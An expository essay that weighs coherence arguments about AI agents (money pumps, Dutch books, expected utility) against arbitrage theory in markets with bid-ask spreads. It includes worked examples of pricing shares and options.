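# What arbitrage theory with trading costs implies about how coherent AI agents must be

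## Coherence arguments about AI agents and the theory of arbitrage

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent must keep its beliefs and preferences consistent, in some exact sense, or risk losing things it values for nothing in return. Philosophers and statisticians have used such arguments since the 1930s to defend the rules of probability, and later the theory of expected utility, as standards of rational thought. Writers on artificial intelligence use them to predict that capable AI systems will not leave themselves open to pointless losses, and so will come to behave like the consistent agents of economic theory.

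Asset pricing theory, which studies what prices can coexist in a market, rests on a similar idea. An arbitrage is a set of trades that requires no net outlay, cannot lose money and may make some. The theory assumes that traders soon remove any such opportunity, and derives what prices must look like as a result. Financial economists have also studied markets where trading is costly because buyers pay more than sellers receive, brokers charge fees, and some traders cannot sell what they do not own. Under those conditions, many inconsistent prices offer no one a sure profit. The usual arguments about AI leave out these trading costs.

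### The claim about advanced AI

The claim goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. He gave the reasoning in a short conference talk in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He argued that any agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or others can exploit it, meaning that it loses resources "with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, wasting time and energy without ever improving his position by his own standards.

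Omohundro thought that markets and natural selection push agents towards consistency, but only where a competitor is currently exploiting a weakness. A self-improving AI, he argued, would look for every possible vulnerability in its own structure and would have a reason to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". He did not say what level of resource use would justify leaving a vulnerability in place.

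Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, put the claim in terms of dominated strategies in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A dominated strategy is a course of action that ends worse, by the agent's own standards, than another available one. Yudkowsky describes a large family of theorems which show that if an agent avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour, an observer can view it as having a matching kind of consistency. His prediction about AI is more guarded than Omohundro's. He grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but if humans cannot detect circular behaviour in a powerful system, it will look to them like an expected utility maximiser.

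Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines an argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility. Its first premise is that an agent that violates any one of four axioms will accept a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss. Its second is that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way, because its makers will put great effort into making it competent. Advanced AI will therefore satisfy the axioms and, by a mathematical theorem, maximise expected utility. Bales rejects this argument but thinks a weaker version may survive, in which the threat of exploitation pushes AI some way towards consistency. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways such a push could affect a real system: the system may reform itself, its makers may design or select for consistency, or consistent systems may outcompete inconsistent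 ones. Grace adds that an incentive for something does not mean it will happen.

All of this depends on whether an inconsistent agent really does face a guaranteed loss. That is a question about trades.

### Expected utility, money pumps and Dutch books

A bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of £3, the average of the two payoffs weighted by their chances. Expected utility theory applies the same calculation to everything an agent cares about. A utility function U assigns each outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it, and the agent's credences Cr, its degrees of belief, supply the weights. The expected utility of an act a is then

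EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(outcome of a in state s),

with the sum running over all states of the world s. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the act with the highest total.

Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone violates it if she has no preference between a job in law and a job in music, and still has none when the law job pays an extra £100 a year. If she had been indifferent, the extra money would have made her prefer the law job. Transitivity is the axiom that an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Independence is the axiom that an agent that prefers X to Y still does so when both options have the same chance of being replaced by the same third option. Continuity is the axiom that an agent that prefers A to B and B to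 C will choose a gamble between A and C over a certain B if the chance of C is small enough, and will choose B if that chance is large enough. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it maximises expected utility.

The usual defence of the axioms is the money pump, a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. Yudkowsky's example is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive mushroom and pays a penny to switch to pineapple, then accepts free switches to onion and back to mushroom, ending with the original slice and a penny less.

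A diner who knew what was coming could refuse one of the swaps. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore requires that the agent know the whole sequence of offers in advance, and constructs a pump that works anyway. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and holds A. The trader first offers to swap A for A⁻, which is A minus a small payment. If the agent declines, the trader offers B for A, and if it declines again, C for A. Now reason backwards:

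- At the last offer the agent would take C, since it prefers C to A.
- At the second offer the real choice is therefore between B and C, and the agent would take B.
- At the first offer the real choice is therefore between A⁻ and B. The agent prefers A to B by some margin, so if the payment is small enough it also prefers A⁻ to B, and it pays.

It has paid for A, which it held at the start and could have kept for nothing. Foresight is what leads it there.

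The money-pump argument requires the assumption that a strict preference is always worth some payment, however small. Gustafsson adopts it to block the reply that the agent never pays for anything. Yudkowsky addresses the same worry in a footnote, where he asks readers to imagine a stronger preference if a taste in pizza is too weak to be worth a penny. Ignoring the strength of the preference is harmless when trades are free, but when each trade costs the trader something, the preference must be strong enough for the agent's payment to cover that cost.

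A Dutch book exploits an agent's beliefs the way a money pump exploits its preferences. It is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose it money in every outcome. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails, and bets accordingly, will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and $0.70 for one that pays $1 on tails. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they lose $0.30 however the coin lands.

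### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that the rules of probability are exactly the rules a bookmaker must follow to avoid a Dutch book. Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, gives the result in modern notation. A bookmaker names a price p(A) for each event A. At that price the bookmaker will sell, or buy, any number of tickets that pay 1 if A happens and 0 if it does not. Write 1_A for what one such ticket pays. A bookmaker who sells α tickets on A ends up with

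α · (p(A) − 1_A),

and a negative α means buying. The bookmaker is coherent if no finite combination of these bets gives one side a gain of at least some fixed ε > 0 in every outcome.

De Finetti's theorem is that the bookmaker is coherent if and only if p is a finitely additive probability, meaning that no price is negative, the price of an event certain to happen is 1, and p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) whenever A and B cannot both happen.

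A bookmaker who breaks either of the first two conditions lets customers make a sure profit. If a price is negative, the bookmaker pays customers to take a ticket that can only bring them money. If a ticket certain to pay 1 sells for less than 1, customers profit by buying it, and if it sells for more, they profit by selling it to the bookmaker.

Additivity takes three bets. Suppose A and B exclude each other and the bookmaker quotes 0.30 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.80 for "A or B". A trader buys a ticket on A, buys a ticket on B, and sells the bookmaker a ticket on "A or B". The trader pays out 0.70, takes in 0.80, and is 0.10 ahead. If A happens, the ticket on A pays 1, which is exactly what the trader owes on the third ticket. If B happens, the ticket on B covers the debt in the same way. If neither happens, nobody owes anything. The trader keeps 0.10 whatever the outcome. In general the trader's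 total is

[1_A − p(A)] + [1_B − p(B)] + [p(A or B) − 1_(A or B)] = p(A or B) − p(A) − p(B),

because 1_A + 1_B = 1_(A or B) when the events exclude each other. If the right-hand side is positive, the trader has a sure gain. If it is negative, the trader reverses all three bets and has a sure gain again. Only a value of zero leaves the bookmaker safe.

For the converse, suppose p is a probability. Then every bet at the bookmaker's prices, and every combination of these bets, has an expected value of zero under p. A combination that paid at least ε in every outcome would have an expected value of at least ε, so no such combination exists.

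### The fundamental theorem of asset pricing

A market now takes the place of the bookmaker. There are finitely many possible outcomes ω at one future date. Asset i costs sᵢ today and pays Sᵢ(ω) if ω occurs. One of the assets is cash, which costs 1 and pays 1. A portfolio H lists how many units of each asset a trader holds, with negative numbers for short sales (sales of assets the trader does not own). Here an arbitrage is a portfolio that has zero or negative cost (H·s ≤ 0), never pays a negative amount (H·S(ω) ≥ 0 for every ω), and pays a positive amount in at least one outcome.

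The fundamental theorem of asset pricing, in this frictionless and finite form, is that no arbitrage exists if and only if there is a probability distribution Q that gives every outcome a positive probability and makes each asset's price equal to its expected payoff:

E_Q[Sᵢ] = sᵢ for every asset i.

Such a Q is a pricing measure. One half of the proof repeats the last step of de Finetti's. If Q exists, a portfolio's cost equals its expected payoff under Q. A payoff that is never negative and sometimes positive has a positive expectation, so a portfolio with that payoff cannot cost zero or less. The other half uses the separating-hyperplane theorem. If no zero-cost portfolio has such a payoff, a hyperplane separates the zero-cost payoffs from those that are never negative and sometimes positive, and its coefficients, scaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities Q. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage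 and Rational Decisions*, calls this theorem the place "where the numbers come from" in rational choice theory generally. With finitely many outcomes, a spreadsheet can do the calculation. Nau sets up two linear programs, one solving for probabilities that give every acceptable trade a non-negative value, the other for a combination of those trades that loses for certain. Only one of the two has a non-zero solution.

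De Finetti's theorems and those of finance are closely related, but finance researchers took a long time to notice. Nau and McCardle (1991) trace the arbitrage principle from de Finetti's work of 1937 through the statisticians' debates of the 1960s and 1970s. They also find it separately in finance, from Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller's 1958 theorem on how firms finance themselves to the pricing of options. In a 2001 paper that Maggis quotes, Nau described the asset pricing theorem of the 1970s as de Finetti's result "with discounting thrown in", found forty years late. Maggis attributes much of the neglect to language, since de Finetti wrote the 1931 paper in Italian, as a discursive argument with little formal mathematics.

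Nau's remark is slightly too strong. De Finetti's bookmaker prices every event, so the quotes are the probability. A market usually trades fewer assets than there are outcomes, and then many pricing measures fit the same prices. For example, if a share costs 10 and will be worth 12, 10 or 8, any Q that gives the top and bottom outcomes equal weight reproduces the price. Suppose a new ticket pays 1 if the share ends at 12. A trader who borrows 2 and buys a quarter of a share spends 0.50 of their own money and receives 1, 0.50 or 0 after repaying the loan, which is at least what the ticket pays in every outcome. No cheaper portfolio does this, so 0.50 is the ticket's superhedging price, the least money that buys a portfolio paying at least as much as the claim in every outcome. At a higher price, anyone could sell the ticket, buy the portfolio and keep the difference. De Finetti later proved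 in general that a new price is coherent with the old ones if and only if it lies in a closed interval, which here runs from 0 to 0.50. So even without trading costs, consistency with the prices already quoted may only narrow a new price to a range.

A pricing measure also doesn't have to match anyone's beliefs. Nau explains that, for each trader in a market without arbitrage, it combines the trader's own probabilities with the value of an extra dollar to that trader in each outcome. If two people think a recession is equally likely, the one who would be poor in a recession will pay more for a ticket that pays out in one. So an AI agent whose prices allow no arbitrage behaves as if it had a probability distribution, but its actual opinions could differ from that distribution.

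### Sure gains and gains that are only possible

The other difference between the two theorems is that de Finetti's coherence rules out only trades that gain in every outcome, while the finance condition also rules out trades that cannot lose and might gain. For example, suppose a share will be worth either 12 or 9. Ignoring interest, someone who buys it for 9 cannot lose and might gain 3, so the finance condition rules out that price, but de Finetti's coherence allows it.

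| Price of the share | Buyer's profit if it ends at 12 | Buyer's profit if it ends at 9 | Buyer's position | Chance of 12 that fits the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | +2.00 | −1.00 | An ordinary risk | 1/3 |
| 9.00 | +3.00 | 0 | Arbitrage, but no sure gain | 0 |
| 8.50 | +3.50 | +0.50 | A sure gain | None |

A price of 9 still fits one probability distribution, the one that gives the higher value zero probability. A bookmaker who quoted that price would be coherent in de Finetti's sense but would give buyers a chance to gain 3 with no risk of loss. The finance theorem excludes this case by requiring Q to give every outcome a positive probability.

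Maggis distinguishes three grades of arbitrage. A uniformly strong arbitrage gains at least some fixed ε > 0 in every outcome, which is the same as a Dutch book. A strong arbitrage gains something in every outcome, but the gains need not have a positive lower bound. The weakest grade has zero probability of a loss and a positive probability of a gain, under a reference probability. With finitely many outcomes, every strong arbitrage is uniformly strong, because the smallest of finitely many positive gains is itself a positive lower bound. With infinitely many outcomes, a strong arbitrage need not be uniformly strong. Maggis gives the example of a gamble priced at 0 that pays a number between 0 and 1, but never 0 itself. The buyer always wins something, but the win can be arbitrarily small, and the price is still coherent.

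The distinction already weakens the argument about AI somewhat. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid the risk of a bad outcome, even when that risk is one in a billion. The payment reduces the agent's risk and gives nobody a sure gain at the agent's expense, even if it looks foolish. Gustafsson calls the argument for continuity only "almost" a money-pump argument. Bales concludes that the premise about guaranteed losses fails, or at least lacks support, for this axiom. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work against AI systems, while the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that it does not.

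### What the frictionless setting assumes

De Finetti's bookmaker buys and sells each bet at the same price. De Finetti imposed this rule because a person who could choose which single bet to make would reveal a taste for risk along with a degree of belief, and having to take either side removes that distortion. Yudkowsky has an imaginary reader ask "what sort of crazy bookie" would do this, and agrees that it is a bad idea in real life because a better-informed customer will pick the profitable side. He treats the Dutch book as shorthand for a longer story that assumes only that the agent prefers more to less.

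But the single price matters, as another of Yudkowsky's examples shows. Alice has 8 apples and an orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3, and ends with 5 apples and an orange. She loses apples because she buys oranges at 4 apples each and sells them at 2 or 3. Yudkowsky blames the lack of a consistent rate of exchange between the fruits. But she would also have lacked a single rate if she had bought at 2 and sold at 4, and then nobody could have taken apples from her by trading back and forth.

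Trades can also be of any size. The number of tickets α and the holdings H can be any real numbers, positive or negative, so a trader can sell short without restriction and multiply a tiny gain until it is worth having. For the bookmaker, this means that a bet acceptable at one dollar is acceptable at a million, and that bets acceptable one at a time are acceptable all together. The payoffs are also in money. In *New book*, an announcement of his monograph, Nau (2025) concedes that this limits where the theory applies. An AI agent may have goals with no obvious price in dollars.

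The argument requires that trades carry no fees. In the three-bet proof, the trader made a sure gain of 0.10 on three tickets. A fee of 0.04 per ticket would total 0.12 and turn that gain into a sure loss of 0.02, even though the bookmaker's prices would be just as inconsistent.

Finally, exploiting an incoherent agent takes an opponent. De Finetti wrote that the incoherent bookmaker will surely lose "as far as his opponent will be able to exploit his mistake". To do so deliberately, the opponent must be present, want the profit, know the agent's prices and have the means to trade. Omohundro's traveller loses without an opponent, but only because his own preferences happen to lead him round the circle.

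Economists and statisticians have relaxed these assumptions. Nau weakens completeness to obtain separate buying and selling prices, and represents the resulting beliefs as probability intervals. In finance, Elyès Jouini and Hédi Kallal proved a version of the fundamental theorem for markets where the two prices differ. For an AI agent, the question is which violations of consistency still lead to a loss once trades cost money, come in limited sizes and need an informed and willing counterparty.

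## Arbitrage when buying and selling prices differ

A dealer who quotes a share at 99 to 101 will buy it for 99 and sell it for 101. The lower price is the bid and the higher one the ask. Anyone who buys from the dealer and sells straight back loses 2, so the spread acts as a charge on trading, proportional to the amount traded. (Fixed fees and bans on short selling change the theory in other ways.)

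Brokers' fees are only one source of spreads. Jouini (2000), in *Price functionals with bid–ask spreads*, describes the bid as the price at which a seller is sure to find an immediate buyer, and the ask as the price at which a buyer is sure to find an immediate seller. He cites a study of French shares in which the spread, relative to the price, could double within a day and triple within a year. A model with one underlying price and a constant percentage cost cannot capture this variation, so Jouini treats the bid and the ask as separate prices that can move independently.

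### The Jouini–Kallal theorem

In *Martingales and Arbitrage in Securities Markets with Transaction Costs* (1995), Elyès Jouini and Hédi Kallal extended the fundamental theorem of asset pricing to markets with bid-ask spreads. They showed that such a market has no arbitrage if and only if some process between the bid and ask prices is a martingale under an equivalent probability measure.

A process here is a price for each asset at each date, which may depend on what has happened so far. It lies between the bid and the ask if, at every date and in all circumstances, each price is at least the bid and at most the ask. Economists often call these shadow prices, and nobody has to trade at them.

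A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. If a share's price is a martingale, no plan for buying and selling it at that price has a positive expected profit.

A probability measure is equivalent to the original one if both assign zero probability to the same events. With finitely many outcomes, this means that every outcome gets a positive probability. Jouini and Kallal also assume that cash trades without a spread and earns no interest.

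A market with spreads has no arbitrage exactly when there are shadow prices within the spreads that would allow no arbitrage in a market without spreads. *Transaction Costs in Financial Models* (Bouchard and Jouini, 2010) explains why such prices rule out arbitrage in the real market. A trader who made the same trades at the shadow prices would pay no more for each purchase and receive no less for each sale, and so would end at least as rich. If the shadow prices are a martingale, even these better terms allow no arbitrage, so the real terms don't either.

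The other direction is harder. With infinitely many outcomes, Jouini and Kallal had to assume that there is no "free lunch", which is stronger than assuming no arbitrage because it also excludes sequences of trades that only approach an arbitrage in the limit. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing in Finite Discrete Time Markets* (Rola, 2014) reports that Grigoriev later showed the absence of arbitrage is enough for a market with cash and one risky asset traded at finitely many dates, but that the case of several risky assets was still open. With finitely many outcomes, as in all the examples below, the two assumptions are equivalent.

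### A proof for one period

In *Arbitrage, linear programming and martingales in securities markets with bid-ask spreads*, Ortu (2001) proved the finite case with linear programming, which minimises or maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The argument is short when there is only one period.

Cash costs 1 today and pays 1 tomorrow. Asset i has bid bᵢ and ask aᵢ today, and tomorrow it pays Sᵢ(ω) if outcome ω occurs, with no further trading cost. A trader buys uᵢ ≥ 0 units of asset i, sells vᵢ ≥ 0 units, and holds c in cash, where a negative c is a loan. The portfolio costs

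c + Σ (aᵢuᵢ − bᵢvᵢ)

today, and in outcome ω it pays

c + Σ (uᵢ − vᵢ) · Sᵢ(ω).

Now take any claim X that pays X(ω) in outcome ω, and write π(X) for its superhedging price. Finding the cheapest portfolio that pays at least X(ω) in every outcome is a linear program with one constraint for each outcome. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem with one variable for each constraint of the first. Here the dual is to choose numbers q(ω) ≥ 0 that maximise Σ q(ω)X(ω), subject to

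Σ q(ω) = 1, and

bᵢ ≤ Σ q(ω)Sᵢ(ω) ≤ aᵢ for every asset i.

The numbers q(ω) must add up to 1 because the trader can hold or borrow any amount of cash. The upper limit aᵢ applies because the trader can buy asset i, and the lower limit bᵢ because the trader can sell it. So the numbers allowed in the dual problem are exactly the pricing measures, the probability distributions under which every asset's expected payoff lies between its bid and its ask. An asset's expected payoff is its shadow price today, and its actual payoff is its shadow price tomorrow.

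Suppose first that some pricing measure q gives every outcome a positive probability. Since the trader buys at the ask and sells at the bid, any portfolio costs at least its expected payoff under q. As in the frictionless theorem, an arbitrage would have a positive expected payoff, so it could not cost zero or less.

Conversely, suppose that there is no arbitrage. For any outcome ω₀, consider a ticket that pays 1 in ω₀ and 0 otherwise. Holding 1 in cash superhedges the ticket, so the linear program is feasible. Any portfolio that superhedges the ticket pays a positive amount in ω₀ and never pays a negative amount, so it must have a positive cost, or it would be an arbitrage. Since the program is feasible and its cost is bounded below by zero, it attains its minimum, so π of the ticket is positive. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the dual problem has the same optimal value, so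 some pricing measure gives ω₀ a positive probability. Such a measure exists for each outcome. Their average satisfies all the constraints, because the constraints are linear, and gives every outcome a positive probability.

The duality theorem also yields a formula for the superhedging price of any claim:

π(X) = the largest value of E_q[X] over all pricing measures q.

As in the frictionless case, a sure gain differs from an arbitrage in that it is possible only if no pricing measure exists at all.

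### A share and a call

Suppose the share quoted at 99 to 101 is the only asset besides cash. Tomorrow it will be worth 120 or 90, and its holder can turn it into cash at that value without cost. If q is the probability of a rise, the expected payoff is

120q + 90(1 − q) = 90 + 30q.

This lies between 99 and 101 if q is between 0.30 and 0.367. Every q in that range gives each outcome a positive probability, so there is no arbitrage.

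A call with a strike of 100 is the right to buy the share for 100 tomorrow. It pays 20 if the share rises and nothing if it falls, so its expected payoff is 20q, which lies between 6 and 7.33.

The portfolio behind the upper figure is two thirds of a share and a loan of 60. The shares cost 67.33 at the ask, so the trader puts in 7.33. If the share rises, they are worth 80, and the trader has 20 after repaying the loan. If it falls, they are worth 60, and the trader has nothing left after repaying the loan. The call has the same payoffs. If someone offered 8 for the call, the trader could sell it, buy this portfolio and keep 0.67 in either outcome.

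The lower figure comes from the reverse trades. Suppose someone offers to sell the call for 5. A trader buys it, short-sells two thirds of a share at the bid price, receiving 66, and sets aside 60 of that. If the share rises, the 60 and the call's payoff of 20 cover the 80 needed to buy back the stock. If it falls, the 60 alone is enough. In both cases the trader has 66 − 60 − 5 = 1 left over. At any price from 6 to 7.33, neither strategy makes money.

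| Quote for the share | Probabilities of a rise that fit | Prices of the call without arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 both ways | 0.333 | 6.67 |
| 99 to 101 | 0.30 to 0.367 | 6.00 to 7.33 |
| 130 to 132 | None | None, since the share's own price is an arbitrage |

If the share can be bought and sold at 100, only one probability fits that price, and the call must cost 6.67. If the share's buying and selling prices differ by 2, the call's price can fall within a range 1.33 wide.

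But a spread doesn't prevent arbitrage at every quote. If the dealer quotes the share at 130 to 132, a trader can sell it short for 130 and buy it back tomorrow for 120 or 90, making a profit of 10 or 40. The spread of 2 doesn't prevent this because the trader makes only one trade at the dealer's prices. The expected payoff is at most 120 whatever the probability of a rise, so no pricing measure gives the share a price as high as the bid of 130.

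The example assumed that tomorrow's trades are free. Zhang (2026), in *Discrete asset pricing under transaction costs and model uncertainty*, proves the one-period theorem with spreads at both dates. The condition is that, for some probabilities, tomorrow's expected bid is no higher than today's ask and tomorrow's expected ask is no lower than today's bid. If the share will trade at 119 to 121 after a rise and at 89 to 91 after a fall, the probability of a rise can be anywhere from 0.267 to 0.40. A claim that pays 20 in cash after a rise is then worth between 5.33 and 8.00. Zhang doesn't treat such bounds as superhedging prices, because that would take a further proof, but they are superhedging prices in this example. Buying two thirds of a share with the help of a 59.33 loan costs the trader 8.00 today and, once the trader has sold at the bid and repaid the loan, leaves exactly 20 after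 a rise or 0 after a fall.

Interest rates can also have a spread, with borrowers paying a higher rate than lenders receive. Roux (2018), in *The fundamental theorem of asset pricing under proportional transaction costs*, shows that the imaginary market then also needs an interest rate between the two. In the share example, a 1% charge on loans would raise the superhedging price of the call from 7.33 to 7.93.

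### Why a bundle can cost less than its parts

Without spreads, the price of a bundle of claims that the market can replicate is the sum of the prices of its parts. With spreads, the superhedging price is only sublinear. This means that

π(X + Y) ≤ π(X) + π(Y), and π(λX) = λ · π(X) for every λ ≥ 0.

A put with a strike of 100 is the right to sell the share for 100 tomorrow, so it pays 10 if the share falls to 90. The table shows the cheapest way to hedge the call, the put, and the two together when the share can be bought for 101 and sold for 99.

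| Claim | Pays at 120 | Pays at 90 | Cheapest hedge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 20 | 0 | Buy 2/3 of a share, borrow 60 | 7.33 |
| Put | 0 | 10 | Sell 1/3 of a share short, hold 40 in cash | 7.00 |
| Both | 20 | 10 | Buy 1/3 of a share, borrow 20 | 13.67 |

Hedging the two claims separately costs 14.33 and involves buying two thirds of a share at 101 and selling a third at 99. Hedging them as a bundle involves buying only a third of a share, because the overlapping orders cancel. This saves the spread of 2 on the other third, which is 0.67. Jouini gives the same reason for sublinearity in general, which is that some orders to buy and sell the same security may offset each other when a trader combines two hedging strategies.

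In the duality formula, the call is worth most when the probability of a rise is 0.367, and the put when it is 0.30. The bundle's price must use one probability for both claims, so it can't exceed the sum of their separate maximum values and may be lower.

Put-call parity, the relation between the prices of calls and puts, is a standard test of consistent pricing. When the share's buying and selling prices differ, buying a put and constructing one can cost different amounts, so parity fails in this form, yet nobody can profit from the difference. The share pays the same as a call, minus a put, plus 100 in cash. If the share trades at 100 both ways, a trader can buy the put for 6.67 or construct it for the same amount by buying the call, selling the share short and holding 100 in cash. If the share instead sells for 99 and costs 101 to buy, the put costs 7.00, but constructing it from a call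 bought at 7.33 costs 7.33 − 99 + 100 = 8.33.

*Put-Call Parities, absence of arbitrage opportunities and non-linear pricing rules* (Bastianello, Chateauneuf and Cornet, 2022) proves a general version. It distinguishes two forms of the parity, one for constructing the share from the options and one for constructing the put. The forms are equivalent when there are no spreads. With spreads, the form for the share can still hold, but the form for the put must fail somewhere. The form for the share holds here, because buying the call at 7.33, selling a put at its lowest price of 6.33 and holding 100 costs 101, which is the ask for the share. The paper also notes that when exchanges first introduced puts, researchers found them selling for less than it cost to construct them. Such prices are compatible with the absence of arbitrage, even though they look inconsistent to someone who expects them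 to add up.

With spreads and several trading dates, superhedging a claim can be cheaper than replicating it (matching its payoff exactly). This cannot happen in a frictionless market without arbitrage. In Jouini's example, a trader could replicate a call by adjusting a holding of shares many times. If each adjustment is expensive enough, it is cheaper to buy a whole share at the start and keep it, even though the share always pays more than the call.

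### Which prices are still possible

The superhedging price is an upper limit, and real trades can happen below it. Jouini therefore asked which prices are reasonable at all. He wrote p(C) for the price at which someone can buy a claim C and imposed four axioms:

- **Sublinearity.** A bundle costs no more than its parts, and twice the claim costs twice as much.
- **Lower semi-continuity.** If claims arbitrarily close to C are available for some price, C itself costs no more than that.
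- **No arbitrage.** A claim that never pays a negative amount and sometimes pays a positive one has a positive price.
- **A ceiling.** No claim costs more than its superhedging price, because nobody would pay more for it than for a portfolio that pays at least as much.

Jouini proved that a price rule satisfying all four axioms exists if and only if the Jouini–Kallal condition holds. Every such rule prices each claim between its lowest and highest expected values under the martingale measures. Pricing every claim at its highest expected value satisfies the axioms. In the share example, a second dealer could quote the call at 6.50 to 7.00 and satisfy all the axioms.

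The first axiom's assumption that price is proportional to quantity is the hardest to justify, and Jouini concedes that it is "less natural" than the rest. A large order may get better terms from a broker, but it may also use up the best offers and have to be filled at worse prices. He accepts the assumption for reasonable quantities because the net effect is unclear. So the theorem drops the frictionless assumption of a single price for buying and selling, but keeps the assumption that the price per unit doesn't depend on the amount traded.

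Jouini and Kallal (1999), in *Viability and Equilibrium in Securities Markets with Frictions*, studied when a market with frictions can be in equilibrium, with every trader content to keep what they have. Bouchard and Jouini report that Jouini and Kallal proved that these bounds on a claim's price are the tightest anyone can infer from equilibrium without knowing the traders' preferences.

In a frictionless market where traders can replicate every claim, each claim has a single price, prices are additive and the pricing measure is unique. These three properties are lost when buying and selling prices differ. But prices are still monotone, meaning that a claim never costs less than another if it pays at least as much in every outcome. At least one measure must also still fit all the quotes together.

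The loss of additivity is easiest to see with tickets that pay 1. In the share example, superhedging a ticket on a rise costs 0.367 and superhedging one on a fall costs 0.70. The total is 1.067, although exactly one of the tickets will pay. If de Finetti's bookmaker quoted these prices, a customer could sell the bookmaker both tickets and gain 0.067 for certain. A dealer with spreads can instead buy at the lower ends of the ranges, 0.30 and 0.633, so a customer who sells the dealer both tickets receives 0.933 and owes 1.

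Bastianello and colleagues study a class of pricing rules in which the ask prices of such tickets determine the price of every other claim. They show that such a rule has no arbitrage if and only if some additive set of ticket prices lies at or below the asks and prices a guaranteed payment correctly. Here, prices of 0.35 for a rise and 0.65 for a fall meet this condition. If the dealer asked only 0.35 and 0.60, no additive prices would meet it, and a customer could buy both tickets for 0.95 and collect 1. Statisticians call paired bid and ask prices like the dealer's lower and upper previsions, and *Envelopes of equivalent martingale measures and a generalized no-arbitrage principle* (2021) uses these previsions directly as bid and ask prices.

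Quotes that are each reasonable on their own can still allow arbitrage when combined. Zhang gives an example with two assets, each of which a trader can sell for 0.45 or buy for 0.50. The first will be worth 1.2 in one outcome and 0.1 in the other, and the second the reverse. The first asset's quote implies a probability of about a third for the first outcome, but the second's implies about two thirds, so no single probability fits both. A trader who buys one of each pays 1.00 and receives 1.30 whatever happens.

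These theorems about markets suggest that an agent trading at prices like those in the share example would be safe from arbitrage without having a definite probability for a rise. An agent whose quotes resembled Zhang's would not be safe, even though checking its prices one at a time would reveal nothing wrong.

### More than one date

With several dates, the shadow price must stay inside the spread at every date and be a martingale over the whole period. Checking each step separately isn't enough. For example, suppose everyone knows that the midprice, halfway between bid and ask, will be 100 today, 101 tomorrow and 102 the day after. The half-spread, the cost of one trade measured from the midprice, is 0.6.

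| | Middle price | Half-spread of 0.6 | Half-spread of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 99.4 to 100.6 | 99 to 101 |
| Tomorrow | 101 | 100.4 to 101.6 | 100 to 102 |
| The day after | 102 | 101.4 to 102.6 | 101 to 103 |

A half-spread of 0.6 protects the dealer against one-day trades but not against the two-day trade. Someone who buys today and sells tomorrow loses 0.2, as does someone who buys tomorrow and sells the day after. But someone who buys today and sells two days later pays 100.6, receives 101.4 and gains 0.8. Since nothing is uncertain, a martingale has to be constant here, and no single number lies between the buying and selling prices on all three days.

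With a half-spread of 1, the number 101 lies in all three ranges, so there is no arbitrage. The middle price is still certain to rise by 2, which would be an arbitrage if people could trade at that price. More generally, Jouini points out that adding proportional costs to an arbitrage-free price never creates an arbitrage, but a market with costs can be free of arbitrage even when the underlying price is not.

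This kind of protection can be fragile. If today's ask fell from 101 to 100.99, a trader could buy the share, wait two days and gain a penny. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing under Proportional Transaction Costs* (Schachermayer, 2002) introduced a stricter condition, robust no arbitrage, which requires that a market stay free of arbitrage after a small cut in its spreads. The condition holds exactly when there is a martingale that stays strictly between the bid and ask prices whenever the two differ.

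Whether to assume this is a matter of judgement. In 2000, Jouini objected to a similar assumption in another model. He argued that competing dealers will narrow their spreads until any further cut would create an arbitrage, so real markets may be only just free of arbitrage. He later favoured robust no arbitrage in work with Bouchard, largely because the mathematics then works without further assumptions. The earlier objection seems more relevant to agents. If an agent's inconsistencies are harmless only because trading costs just cover them, slightly lower costs would make the agent exploitable.

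### When nobody agrees on the odds

The probabilities of the outcomes have played almost no part so far, and Zhang makes this precise by replacing the single probability distribution with a family of rival models. Zhang defines an arbitrage as a trade that costs nothing, loses money in no outcome, and has a positive probability of making money under at least one model. If every outcome is possible under some model, the theorem still holds. There is no arbitrage if and only if a shadow price inside the spread is a martingale under a measure that gives every outcome a positive probability.

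Rival models affect which trades are arbitrages only through the outcomes they allow. To prove this, we can choose a model for each outcome that gives it a positive probability, then average the chosen models. The average gives every outcome a positive probability, and the same trades are arbitrages under it as under the rival models. For example, if one analyst thinks the share has a 5% chance of rising and another thinks it has a 95% chance, the call is still worth between 6 and 7.33.

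Disagreement about which outcomes are possible does change the call's price range. Suppose a new model adds 80 as a possible final price for the share, which is still quoted at 99 to 101. The old hedge for the call would leave its holder 6.67 short if the share fell to 80. The cheapest replacement is to buy half a share and borrow 40, which costs 10.50. It pays 20 at 120, nothing at 80, and 5 at 90, where the call pays nothing. The range for the call widens to between 6 and 10.50, however unlikely anyone thinks a fall to 80 is.

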